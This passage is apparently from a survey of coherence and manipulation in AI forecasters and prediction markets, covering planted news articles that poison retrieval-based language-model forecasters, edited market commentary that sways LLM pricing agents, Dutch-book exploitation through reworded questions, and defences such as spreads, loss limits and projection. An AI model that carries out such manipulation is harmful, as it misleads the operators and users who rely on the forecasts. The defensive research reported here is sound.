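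The natural conditionals came from a strategy game. Each model made a forecast from a report on the game so far, then learned one true fact about the next 30 turns and forecast again. The forecasts moved by 0.17 on average, but the facts justified an average move of only 0.07. When the fact mattered, the forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, so the error was mostly in the size of the change.

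Lee and colleagues warn against reading this as a constant exaggeration, since the moves grew roughly one for one with the justified shifts. The models also answered only once per condition, with little reasoning, and some of the movement could be ordinary variation between runs. The forecasts got clearly worse for one type of fact, a change in the quantity being forecast, such as the loss of three cities when the question was about the number of cities much later. The average squared error rose by 0.053 for these facts, with no such increase for facts about unrelated players.

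An adversary who never lies could exploit this by choosing which true fact to attach to a question. The expected-evidence rule from the fixed checks catches only some of these cases. Suppose A has a probability of 0.40 and B has a probability of 0.50. Learning that B is true should raise A's probability to 0.45, and learning that B is false should lower it to 0.35. A forecaster that overreacts and answers 0.60 and 0.20 still passes, because these also average 0.40. It fails only if it overreacts more in one direction than in the other.

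A forecast may also depend on how relevant the condition seems to the outcome. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found that models judge "if A, then B" statements partly by how likely B is given A and partly by whether A seems relevant to B, with large differences between models. The study measured how acceptable the statements seemed, and whether apparent relevance also distorts numerical forecasts is still open. If it does, a condition that sounds like a cause would raise the forecast by more than it should.

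A question can also contain a premise that nobody has established. "Will the merged airline drop its Oslo route by June?" assumes that two airlines will merge. If the forecaster gives the merger by June a probability of 0.10, a consistent answer can't be higher than 0.10, but a forecaster that accepts the premise might say 0.60. A tester who asks about the merger in a new conversation will catch this, and a trader could make a sure profit of 0.25 per unit of stake. If every question opens with the statement that the airlines merged last week, the forecaster will accept it each time and pass the check.

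### Planted news

Even ordinary news can mislead a forecaster. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 150 prediction-market questions, first alone and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. The news made all four models more accurate on finance but made three of them less accurate on entertainment, though each topic had only 25 questions.

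In one case, a model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it became 65% confident that tariffs would exceed that level, but they didn't. Another question was whether MATS, a research training programme, would open applications in March. Search results about a trucking show with the same initials led the model to misread the question as being about the show, and it changed a correct "yes" to "no".

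Nobody had planted those stories, but *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tests the effect of planted ones. The adversary can publish articles that a news-collecting program will pick up, but cannot access the model, its search tool or its users' queries. The adversary tries to push the probability in a chosen direction, past 50% if possible.

Lu and Zhang tested three forecasters on 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, using a collection of 17.4 million real news articles. Each forecaster searched only the articles collected before the forecast date, had a model rate the results for relevance, summarised the best ones and took the median of five forecasts. Two used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one with basic instructions and the other with a stricter relevance filter and instructions to respect base rates. The third used Hermes 3, with 8 billion parameters.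 Lu and Zhang added machine-written articles to their own copy of the collection and published none of them.

When the basic Qwen forecaster repeated a forecast without any attack, its probability changed by 0.06 on average. Adding any relevant article also tends to raise these models' probabilities. So Lu and Zhang also tested balanced, neutral articles as a control. The table shows the results with five articles per question. The percentages count only forecasts that started below 50%.

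| | Qwen, basic | Qwen, cautious | Hermes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift, neutral articles | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Average shift, articles favouring "yes" | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.16 |
| Forecasts pushed above 50%, neutral articles | 30% | 23% | 32% |
| Forecasts pushed above 50%, articles favouring "yes" | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| Brier score before the attack | 0.250 | 0.184 | 0.226 |
| Brier score after articles favouring "yes" | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.367 |

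A single article pushed 56% of the basic forecaster's eligible forecasts above 50%, and ten pushed 89%. The same articles moved the forecast by almost the same amount, 0.21 or 0.22, whether they carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site.

The more accurate of the two Qwen forecasters was also easier to move. Its filter kept at most five articles, and the planted ones scored higher for relevance than real news because they were written for that question. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false.

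Articles favouring "no" lowered the forecasts substantially, as intended, but they also improved the Brier scores, from 0.250 to 0.217 for the basic Qwen forecaster and from 0.184 to 0.177 for the cautious one. The scores improved because only 15% of the questions had resolved to "yes" and these forecasters' initial probabilities were much too high. An operator who watched only the Brier score would have mistaken the manipulation for an improvement in the forecaster.

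That also shows how weak the forecasters were. A constant answer of 15% would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be harder to sway. A real adversary would also have to get the articles into the news feed in time, a step the experiment skipped. Little can therefore be inferred from the percentages about the systems that now lead ForecastBench, although those systems also read news that anyone can write.

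A consistency check can detect planted news only if the forecaster finds conflicting evidence when it researches related questions. Five false articles raised the probability that Nice would win the French football league from 0.25 to 0.85. If someone then asked whether Nice would fail to win, the forecaster would probably find the same articles and answer about 0.15, which is coherent. But a question about Paris Saint-Germain might lead it to genuine reports and a probability such as 0.80. Only one club can win, so betting at these two prices would guarantee a profit of more than 0.30 per unit of stake. To avoid this inconsistency, the adversary would also have to plant stories about Nice's rivals. Even if the forecaster failed the check, that would show only that the two searches found conflicting evidence, which also happens with genuine news. It wouldn't identify which probability was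 false.

Lu and Zhang tried three defences on the basic Qwen forecaster. The first accepted only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers. It completely stopped articles from unknown sites, but had no effect on articles that falsely carried a listed publisher's name. To stop those, it would need some proof of where an article came from.

The second defence was to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. This made the forecasts more accurate when there was no attack. With one planted article, it reduced the shift to 0.03. With five, the shift was still 0.13, because the false articles were often the majority and determined the median.

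The third filter removed text that a language model can predict unusually well, a common sign of machine writing. It caught all of the original articles, but most articles in a less predictable set got through, and the forecasts still moved by 0.17.

Lu and Zhang also recommend comparing forecasts with an outside reference such as a market price. The market price implied a 1% chance for Nice, so that comparison would have exposed the 0.85 forecast immediately.

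### Distorted prices and market commentary

A market price is a useful reference only if the adversary hasn't moved it too. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with 100 ordinary bettors and one "whale", a bettor with far more money than the others and a fixed, mistaken view of the odds.

In their model, each bettor's order is roughly proportional to their money multiplied by the gap between their own estimate and the price. Buying and selling balance when the price equals the average estimate, weighted by money. If the ordinary bettors are right on average, then

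price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error.

If the true probability is 0.50 and a whale with 40% of the money bets as if it were 0.60, the price settles at 0.54. Smart and colleagues found in their simulations that a whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, which they read as a sign of resilience, but their whale was wrong by only 0.10. By the same calculation, a whale who bets as if the probability were 0.90 causes the same error with 10% of the money. Well-informed bettors profited from the distortion in the simulations, so a manipulator has to value the false price enough to pay for it.

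The distortion grows if other bettors treat the price as information. If a bettor with 20% of the money keeps betting as if the probability were 0.80 when it is really 0.50, the price moves to 0.56. If all the others give equal weight to their own information and the current price, extending the formula gives a price of 0.60. Smart and colleagues found that moderate herding of this kind had little effect on how quickly the price recovered from a shock. When bettors relied on the price alone, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

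AI forecasters that read market prices resemble these herding bettors. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models stay close to the market's probabilities when the prompt includes them. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, the best combination for heavily traded markets gave about a third of the weight to the system's own forecast and the rest to the market price. A distortion of 0.10 in the price, as in the example, would shift this combined forecast by about 0.07.

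This kind of manipulation is hard to detect with a consistency check. A forecaster that copies a false price of 0.60 for a candidate's victory will give 0.40 for defeat, and traders tend to keep the prices of closely related contracts consistent. Related questions that have no market offer the best chance of catching it. If the candidate can't win without a certain state, and the forecaster's own estimate for that state is 0.50, 0.60 for overall victory is too high.

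An adversary can also leave the prices alone and change the text around them. In Lee and Park's experiments on models that set prices for goods, one firm could edit the market information that a rival's model received, but not the model's instructions. Comments about the market generally had larger effects than changes to the format or order of the data. One comment, that the market was stagnating and demand weakening, contained no information because demand in the simulation was fixed.

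Lee and Park used an index of the firms' average profits, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. In markets with two firms, the comment on weak demand reduced the index from 0.61 to −1.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.72 to −0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and Park also tested neutral sentences in the same place on three smaller models. These had much less effect, although in one model they lowered the index by about a fifth as much as the comment on weak demand. Larger models weren't reliably harder to influence. The effect also spread to the other firm, whose information nobody had edited and which changed its price by 83% to 99% as much as the target did.

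Product prices don't have to obey the rules of probability, but a tester could run the equivalent of a paraphrase check by giving the model the same market data with and without the edit. If the edit changes only the number format or the order of the firms, any consistent difference in the response is a fault. When the edit adds commentary, the tester can't tell manipulation from a sensible reaction, because a remark about weak demand may be true in a real market.

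Both defences that Lee and Park tried have the same problem. Deleting the commentary brought GPT-4o's index back up to 0.08, but it would also remove real news. Keeping the commentary and limiting how far the price could move raised the index only to −1.60, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a worse result than no defence.

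## Evidence from real prediction markets

On a prediction market, anyone who finds contradictory prices can trade on them for real money. Traders call this arbitrage, and when it is risk-free it is a Dutch book. Most of the evidence comes from Polymarket, which records trades on a public blockchain, and from Kalshi, a US exchange.

Many people and programs set these prices, so contradictory prices don't show that any single trader is incoherent. Suppose only Adams or Brown can win an election, and each has a contract that pays 1 if that candidate wins. One trader gives Adams a 40% chance and offers the Adams contract at 0.45. Another gives Brown a 40% chance and offers the Brown contract at 0.45. An arbitrageur buys both for 0.90 and collects 1. Both sellers are coherent and expect a profit, but together they are certain to lose 0.10. A language model that posted both prices would lose the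 full 0.10.

### Two estimates for the same year

On Polymarket, a trader can exchange $1 for a YES contract and a NO contract on the same question, or exchange such a pair back for $1. If a question has several possible winners, each has its own YES contract, and exactly one of those contracts pays $1. The YES prices should therefore add up to $1. An arbitrageur can profit by buying YES on every outcome if they add up to less, or NO on every outcome if they add up to more.

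Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such trades in Polymarket questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, which includes the 2024 US presidential election. They grouped each account's trades into windows of about an hour. If an account had assembled a full set of outcomes for less than the set would pay out, or sold a full set for more, they counted the difference as profit.

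Profits totaled about $39.6 million. Around $10.6 million came from trading the YES and NO sides of the same contract, and $29 million from questions with several outcomes. Buying NO contracts on those questions was the most profitable strategy, earning $17.3 million.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found $291,424 for the same year, less than a hundredth as much. Over a longer period, covering events listed through 2025, they found $1.12 million.

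One reason is that they left out trades on the two sides of a single contract. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 0.40 as an offer to sell NO at 0.60, so the two lists of orders should mirror each other. Gebele and colleagues checked 308 million messages over a week and found only 20 mismatches, which looked like errors in the data feed.

They were also stricter about questions with several outcomes. An account had to buy a complete set within ten minutes, or buy contracts and convert them into cash through a Polymarket function within about ten seconds. Saguillo and colleagues let an account leave out unlikely outcomes and estimated what the missing contracts would have cost.

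A count that uses a one-hour window can include profits that depended on luck and were never guaranteed. Suppose a trader buys YES on one of two rival candidates at 0.40. Half an hour later, good news for that candidate arrives, and the trader buys YES on the other at 0.50. The trader has spent 0.90 on a pair that will pay 1, but the prices may never have contradicted each other at any one moment. If the news had been bad, the trader would have been stuck with a losing bet.

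The narrower estimate is therefore closer to what contradictory prices cost the people who post them, though it may miss genuine arbitrage that took longer. It also depends on Gebele and colleagues' decision to exclude 75 conversions that three addresses made within seven minutes in December 2025, because these looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary trading. Including them would have raised the total by a third.

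### Finding contracts that are related

Polymarket groups the possible answers to a single question, but a trader looking for contradictions between different questions has to work out which ones are logically connected.

Saguillo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to look for logically dependent pairs among 305 political questions that ended on the day of the 2024 US election. For each of the 46,360 possible pairs, the model listed the combinations of outcomes that could occur. It labelled 1,576 pairs as dependent, and an automatic check reduced these to 374. The researchers then read those pairs themselves and found that only 13 qualified. In many of the others, the model had confused the popular vote with the Electoral College, or the connection was real but too loose to guarantee a profit, such as the link between winning a swing state and winning the presidency.

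A program that had bet on all 374 pairs would have taken ordinary risks on most of them while treating them as riskless. An adversary facing a language model can avoid this problem by writing both questions and deciding in advance how they are connected.

Traders made little from the 13 genuine pairs. Saguillo and colleagues list profits for four of them, which add up to about $95,000, or 0.2% of the total profit they report. But they counted only pairs in which some outcomes of one question were equivalent to some outcomes of the other. This leaves out one-way implications, such as that a team that wins the final must have won its semifinal.

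A basketball team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a contract on that margin should never cost more than a contract on the team winning. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for violations of this rule in 173 games played in February and March 2026. They recorded the best available prices every few seconds instead of using completed trades.

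Suppose a contract on team A winning costs 0.62, and a contract that pays unless A wins by two or more points costs 0.37. An arbitrageur buys both for 0.99. If A wins by two or more points, the first contract pays 1. If A loses, the second pays 1. If A wins by exactly one point, both pay, but this did not happen in any of the cases Cheng and colleagues found.

They found 290 usable episodes in 8.59 million combinations of prices, nearly all during play and mostly near the end of the game. The median episode lasted 16 seconds. They found only seven episodes in which the two sides of a single contract were mispriced, and the median one lasted 3.6 seconds.

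Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, searched far more widely, using a program that compared contracts' resolution rules and found 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts. They then applied the geometric test from de Finetti's theorem and computed the best set of trades. Arbitrage opportunities lasted longer, and fewer traders took them, when the relations were harder to find or the trades were harder to carry out.

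These results suggest that traders remove obvious contradictions within seconds and leave more obscure ones in place for longer. When a language model answers each question in a new conversation, no similar process removes its contradictions. The model can contradict itself on an event and its negation as easily as on an obscure combination, and the contradiction stays until its operator intervenes.

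### What depth, fees and waiting take away

Cheng and colleagues report a median return of 101 basis points, or 1.01%. A pair of contracts that costs 99 cents and pays a dollar gives that return, so the prices in a typical contradiction were probably off by one cent. Polymarket charged no trading fees on these games, but a fee of one cent per pair would have wiped out that profit.

The amounts on offer were also small. Cheng and colleagues imagined an arbitrageur who spent up to $100 on each episode. In 77% of episodes, too few contracts were available at the best prices to spend that much, and the arbitrageur could buy only about 15 pairs on average in those episodes. The total profit over the month was $559.59, or about $3 per game. Taking everything on offer at the best prices would have raised it to $2,032.75.

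A program that quotes prices sets its own limit on how much anyone can trade at each price. If that limit is $100, an arbitrageur can trade more than most of these basketball contracts allowed. On an exchange, buying the cheapest contracts also raises the price for the next buyer, whereas a language model with fixed weights may quote the next customer the same price.

The arbitrageur that Shi and colleagues simulated earned 3.5% a week after fees and the bid-ask spread. If it could reinvest everything at that rate, its money would grow sixfold in a year. But the simulation assumed an ideal trader who took every available contract in every opportunity and reinvested the money as soon as each contract paid. A real trader would face competition and miss many of the relations. A high percentage return can also be earned on a small amount of money, as the basketball results show.

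Waiting for payment is a separate cost, and Polymarket provides a useful comparison because some arbitrages there don't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates. NO contracts on A and B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. This is the same as holding $1 and a YES contract on C, and Polymarket lets traders make that exchange immediately. If the two NO contracts cost $0.55 and $0.65, and YES on C sells for $0.24, an arbitrageur spends $1.20 and receives $1.24 within seconds.

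There is no such exchange in the other direction. If the three YES contracts cost $0.97 in total, the arbitrageur has to buy them all and wait until the election to collect $1. With six months to go, the return is about 6% a year, which might not be worth the trouble.

In order data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which prices favoured the trade that requires waiting and 36 in which they favoured the one that pays immediately. Traders' profits show the same effect. Of the $1.12 million total, $1.086 million came from conversions and $32,283 from complete sets held until settlement.

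Competition has reduced the profit on conversions too. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, around $0.20 in late 2024 and 2025, and $0.08 by early 2026.

Early payment on an exchange attracts arbitrageurs, whose trades bring the prices back into line. But if a language model doesn't learn from trades, early payment only lets an adversary reuse the money sooner to exploit the same contradiction again.

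The four studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict as much as the figures suggest:

| Study | What it covers | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saguillo and colleagues | Polymarket questions resolved from April 2024 to April 2025 | Profits from full sets of trades within about an hour | $39.6 million |
| Gebele and colleagues | Polymarket events with several outcomes, listed up to the end of 2025 | Profits from quick conversions, or full sets bought within ten minutes | $1.12 million |
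| Cheng and colleagues | 173 basketball games in early 2026 | Profit available between win and margin contracts, at up to $100 per episode | $560 |
| Shi and colleagues | More than 255,000 contracts | Return available to an ideal arbitrageur after fees | 3.5% a week |

These figures describe what remained after traders had competed to remove contradictions, so they are not forecasts of what an incoherent language model would lose. They also come from exchanges that choose their own questions. Polymarket, for example, lets users suggest questions but decides which ones to open.

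### Parlays, where the customer writes the question

A parlay is a single contract on a conjunction of events, called legs, and pays only if all of them happen. Because the customer picks the legs, parlays are the closest a real exchange comes to letting an adversary write the questions.

Kalshi introduced parlays in late September 2025, and they rose from under 3% to roughly 22% of its trading volume in about six months, according to Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) in *LOPMM*. On the first full weekend of the 2026 football season, parlays made up 61% of Kalshi's nearly $5 billion in trading volume, as Ramsey and Gouker (2026) reported in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*.

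During one week in September 2026, Moshrefi and colleagues counted 11.4 million parlay trades on Kalshi, spread over 5.76 million different parlays, so each parlay traded about twice on average. The parlays' legs came from 191,806 single contracts, which could form more than 18 billion pairs, though many of these contracts were never open at the same time. In 87% of trades, the parlay had at most 13 legs, but the longest had 388.

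No exchange can keep a separate list of buyers and sellers for so many contracts. US regulation also bars the exchanges from taking the other side of a trade. Kalshi and Polymarket therefore pass each customer's request to outside market makers, firms that quote prices and trade at them. Each maker calculates a price with its own private model, and the customer can accept or decline it.

The simplest way to price a parlay is to multiply the prices of its legs, but this is correct only if the legs are independent. Suppose a basketball team has a 60% chance of winning, and its star has a 40% chance of scoring 30 points. Multiplying gives a price of 0.24. If the star's best games usually come in wins, the true chance of both might be 0.32, and anyone who buys the parlay at 0.24 gains 0.08 on average.

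Any price from 0 to 0.40 for the parlay is coherent with the prices of these legs, so this isn't a Dutch book. The weakness lasts, though. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a maker that always multiplies the current leg prices never learns from its losses, because sales of the parlay don't affect those prices.

### Why contradictory quotes can be safe

Market makers protect themselves by charging more for parlays, through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Among Kalshi contracts with similar numbers of open positions, Rana and colleagues found that the gap averaged about 5 cents for single events and 12 cents for parlays. For two-leg parlays, the narrowest gap from any one maker averaged 26 cents.

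They then requested prices for 33 parlays, each combining an NBA game with a professional tennis match, two events that should be almost independent. All 33 prices were higher than the product of the legs' prices, and 13 were higher than the price of the cheaper leg, which is the upper limit for a conjunction.

Still, these prices don't necessarily allow a sure profit. Suppose the tennis leg costs 0.40 and the maker sells the parlay at 0.42. To exploit the contradiction, an arbitrageur would have to buy the leg and sell the parlay for more than 0.40. But with a gap of 26 cents between its buying and selling prices, the maker would buy the parlay for only 0.16.

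The quotes are therefore poor deals for customers and poor forecasts if read as probabilities. A language model with the same numbers would be easier to exploit if it had to trade in either direction at a single price. An adversary could buy the leg from it at 0.40, sell it the parlay at 0.42 and make a guaranteed profit of 0.01 per unit of stake.

The makers seem to profit from parlays. Rana and colleagues replayed 5,436 parlay trades on the six NBA games of 7 March 2026. At the prices customers had paid, the makers would have made money on 84.5% of the trades and earned about $244,000 in total. These results cover only one day, and many of the bets depended on the same games, so the usual profit could be quite different.

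So customers who choose the questions can still lose money if the seller charges enough. But most of these customers presumably chose the bets in their parlays for entertainment. An adversary would request prices for many parlays and buy only the underpriced ones.

An adversary on an exchange can also use the public prices of a parlay's legs, which the earlier experiments with language models left out. If a language model gives a team a 60% chance of winning and the contract costs 0.50 on Kalshi, an arbitrageur can buy it there, sell the same contract to the model at 0.60 and keep 0.10. This works even if the model's own answers are perfectly coherent. To avoid a sure loss, its probabilities would also have to match the exchange's prices, apart from fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

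### Pricing every parlay from one distribution

A market maker that took all its prices from a single probability distribution would be safe from Dutch books, but those prices are hard to calculate. Moshrefi and colleagues note that exact pricing with a logarithmic market maker is #P-hard even if customers can combine only two events. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a satisfiability problem.

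ParlayMarket, the design that Rana and colleagues propose, uses a simpler distribution. It stores one number for each event and one for each pair. Ten events need 55 numbers, although they can form 1,023 different contracts (10 single events and 1,013 parlays). The probability of a full list of outcomes x, where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, is proportional to

exp( Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ).

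The number θᵢ makes event i more or less likely by itself, and Wᵢⱼ makes events i and j more or less likely to happen together. Suppose two events have θ values of zero and a W of log 3. The outcomes "neither", "only A" and "only B" each have a weight of 1, and "both" has a weight of 3. Each event then has a probability of 4/6, or 0.67, and the parlay has a probability of 3/6, or 0.50. Multiplying the two events' probabilities would have given only 0.44.

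When someone trades, the market maker adjusts its numbers to move its price toward the one the trade implies. If a purchase raised the parlay's price in this example to 0.60 by changing W alone, "both" would have a weight of 4.5 and the price of each single event would rise to 0.73. In practice, the θ values change as well. Because every price is calculated from the same numbers, a trade in one contract changes the prices of all related contracts.

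The design needs parlay trades to learn how events are connected. In simulations with parlay trading, it lost much less than separate market makers did. When traders bet only on single events, it lost more than the separate market makers, because those bets revealed little about the connections. Even a coherent language model could similarly price a parlay badly if it had never learned how strongly the two events were linked.

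Rana and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how traders behave, the design's expected losses grow no faster than the square of the number of events. They also tested it on the trades from 7 March. As an outside maker competing with Kalshi's quotes, it would have accepted 3,973 of the 5,436 trades and earned about $114,000. This is less than the real makers earned in total, but its profits were steadier relative to their size.

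The formula gives every combination of outcomes a positive probability, even two rivals winning the same election. An adversary could Dutch-book the market maker by selling it that impossible parlay for a small sure profit. Rana and colleagues say a separate program must first handle such logical connections between outcomes.

The second problem is that exact calculation takes too long for large groups of events, so the test on Kalshi data used an approximation called loopy belief propagation. It makes the probabilities for each pair of events agree with those for the individual events, but the probabilities can still contradict each other around a loop of events, as with the five towns that couldn't all disagree with their neighbours.

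### Separate books that share information

Moshrefi and colleagues propose a design that needs less computation, LOPMM, which keeps a separate set of prices for each combination of events that people trade. If every parlay instead has its own independent market maker, traders who learn that a star player is injured can profit from that news once in every parlay that includes the player's team. In a replay of 83 NBA games, independent market makers lost $174,050 in total, while LOPMM made $31 because each parlay's price also depended on the latest prices of its legs.

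Separate conversations with a language model resemble the independent market makers. If the model misjudges a team and nobody corrects it between conversations, an adversary can profit from the same mistake on every question about that team.

LOPMM shares information only from smaller combinations to larger ones, which can create a new contradiction. Suppose A and B each have a price of 0.50, and their parlay has a price of 0.40 because they usually happen together. A trader then moves the price of A to 0.80. Applying LOPMM's pricing rule to this case gives:

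| Contract | Before the trade | After the trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The parlay now costs more than B alone. An adversary who bought B and sold the parlay would be guaranteed 0.14, or 0.07 per unit of stake, if the trade was too small to move the prices. The news about A should also have raised the price of B, since A and B usually happen together. ParlayMarket would have raised it, but LOPMM does not.

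LOPMM's good result on past trades doesn't rule out this attack, because the customers who made those trades weren't trying to create contradictions. Moshrefi and colleagues prove limits on its losses only for informed traders who report their honest beliefs, and an adversary has no reason to report honestly.

### Language models among the traders

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public record of anyone exploiting a language-model trading bot through related questions. This is weak evidence that such bots are safe, because a case could easily go unnoticed in the available data. Polymarket's records show which account made a trade, but not whether a program controlled the account, or what kind. The most profitable account that Saguillo and colleagues found made $2.0 million over 4,049 transactions. They describe the largest accounts as bot-like, but a simple program that adds up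 prices would look the same as a language model.

The losing side is just as hard to identify. If a parlay maker used a language model, its contradictory quotes might look like ordinary mistakes, since each customer sees only the prices they asked for. To show that someone had exploited the model, an investigator would need to know which maker gave each quote and which customer requested it.

A bot that only trades at prices quoted by others can also be vulnerable. AI agents already trade event contracts for users of the investing app Public. Suppose an agent queries its model about each contract in a new conversation and buys whenever the market price is below the model's probability. If the model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the agent will buy both contracts at 0.55 each. It pays 1.10 for a pair that can return at most 1, so anyone who sells it both contracts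 at those prices is sure of a profit. The seller doesn't need to write a question or even know that the buyer is a language model.

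## Protections for a model that quotes prices

The trading agent that bought contracts on both rival candidates could have left a margin for error by buying only when the market price was at least 0.10 below its model's probability. Its model gave each candidate a probability of 0.60, so it would have paid at most 0.50 per contract, or 1.00 for the pair, and nobody could have made a sure profit by selling it both. A program that quotes prices can leave the same margin on both sides by setting its buying price below its probability and its selling price above it.

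### Spreads

A program with a half-spread of h sells each contract at the model's probability plus h and buys it at the probability minus h. Let g be the largest profit per unit of stake that an adversary could guarantee on some set of events by trading at the exact probabilities. With the spread, the adversary pays h more for each contract they buy and receives h less for each one they sell. This reduces their profit by h per unit of stake, however they divide the stake, so the most they can guarantee is g − h. If h is at least g, there is no Dutch book on those events.

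For example, suppose the program gives probabilities of 0.50 for A and 0.60 for "not A". If it buys contracts at those prices, an adversary can sell it both for 1.10 and pay out 1.00, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10. With a half-spread of 0.05, the program buys A at 0.45 and "not A" at 0.55, so the adversary takes in only 1.00 and makes no profit.

Walley stated the general condition in 1991, as Dragonevskiy recounts. Buying and selling prices avoid a sure loss if and only if some coherent set of probabilities fits between them on every event. The spreads don't have to be equal, so an operator can put most of the margin on the price they trust least. In the example, the program could buy and sell A at 0.50 if it bought "not A" at 0.50 and sold it at 0.70.

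Andrews and Sarkar measured a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, which corresponds to a half-spread of 0.2 cents on a one-dollar contract. Mistral Small 3.2, with a mean of 0.199, would need a half-spread of about 20 cents. It would have to sell a contract it priced at 50 cents for 70 and buy it back for 30, and few customers would trade on those terms.

Even for GPT-OSS-120B, a half-spread of a fifth of a cent is too small, because the adversary can see the prices and bet only where the contradiction is larger. The 15 of 100 occasions with a guaranteed profit of at least half a cent would all still be exploitable. With a half-spread of one cent, at most six would be. The operator needs to cover the largest contradiction the adversary can find, and the mean is a poor guide to its size. In Kotawala's example of four rival sectors with probabilities adding to 2.50, the half-spread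 would have to be 37.5 cents.

A very wide spread protects a program from losses but makes its quotes useless as forecasts. In the extreme case, the program buys everything at 0 and sells everything at 1. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar failure in logical reasoning, where a model can appear coherent about a statement and its negation by abstaining. The paper therefore measures coherence and commitment together. An operator comparing two programs should report the width of each program's spread along with the remaining profit.

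Dragonevskiy suggests letting training set the width of the spread. A reward for precise forecasts would narrow it, while traders and bettors who punish unfounded precision would widen it. He conjectures that the width would settle at a level that reflects the model's real uncertainty.

Spreads also do little about a forecast that is coherent and badly wrong, since a buyer who knows better still profits on average.

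### Loss limits

When the model's prices contradict each other by more than the spread, an adversary can repeat the bets for as long as the operator accepts them. A logarithmic market maker limits the loss by moving its price with each trade. On a market of scale w that opens at 0.50, it loses at most w × ln 2.

That limit depends on the opening price. An event that opens at p and then happens can cost up to w × ln(1/p), so a language model that sets the opening price too low can lose much more:

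| Opening price of an event that happens | Largest loss with w = $100 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | $69 |
| 0.10 | $230 |
| 0.01 | $461 |
| 0.001 | $691 |

An adversary would therefore look for events whose probability the model greatly underestimates. The operator can restore a fixed limit by using a smaller w for markets that open near 0 or 1, but each trade then moves the price further, so customers can't buy much at the quoted price.

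The limit also applies to each market separately, so n markets that open at 0.50 can lose n times as much. Three unrelated yes-or-no questions define 254 events that are neither certain nor impossible. If each event has its own market that opens at 0.50 with w = $100, the total possible loss is about $17,600. A single combined market with the same w that starts with equal probabilities for the eight possible outcomes can lose at most $208, however many of the 254 events people trade. However, computing exact prices for combinations becomes very hard as the number of questions grows.

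If the adversary can open markets freely, the limit on each market no longer caps the total loss. Suppose the model prices an event at 0.50 and its negation at 0.60. With w = $100, the adversary makes a guaranteed $1.02 by trading on the pair, which makes the prices consistent. But if the adversary then rewords the two questions, the program opens two new markets at the original inconsistent prices. Repeating this with a thousand rewordings earns about $1,000, while each market stays well within its own limit.

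An operator could charge whoever opens a market the full w × ln 2. That would cover the worst-case loss for a market opening at 0.50, but the customer would pay $69 before placing a bet. A limit on the program's total exposure is cheaper and caps the loss no matter how many markets there are, but an adversary can use up the limit and leave the program unable to trade with anyone else. One person can get around per-customer limits by opening many accounts.

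### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

The operator can remove contradictions before quoting instead of charging for them. Projection does this by replacing a set of incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set. If nearness is measured by straight-line distance, projection improves the set's total Brier score however the questions resolve, a result that Dragonevskiy credits to Predd and colleagues (2009).

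Take 0.50 for A and 0.60 for "not A" again. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors:

| Outcome | Before projection | After projection | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A happens | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| A does not happen | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

The improvement equals the squared distance that the prices moved, 0.05² + 0.05². The coherent prices form a convex shape with the possible outcomes at its corners. The line from the projected point to the original prices and the line from the projected point to the actual outcome meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the projected point towards the outcome would stay inside the shape and get closer to the original prices, so the projected point wouldn't be the nearest one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from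 the original prices to the outcome is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The squared distance to the outcome is the total squared error, so moving the prices to the projected point reduces that error by at least the squared distance they moved.

Dragonevskiy extends this to partial repairs. A program that enforces only some of the logical rules still improves the total score whenever it has to change a price. This is useful because checking full coherence is NP-complete, while checking small groups of questions is feasible.

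The guarantee covers the total squared error, so a single forecast can still get worse. Suppose the model correctly gives A a probability of 0.90, but an adversary words the opposite question so that "not A" gets 0.60. Projection lowers both by 0.25, to 0.65 and 0.35. If A happens, the total squared error falls from 0.37 to 0.245. But the forecast for A is now worse, and the adversary can buy A at 0.65 instead of 0.90. Projection removes the sure profit but lets the adversary move a good forecast by corrupting a related one.

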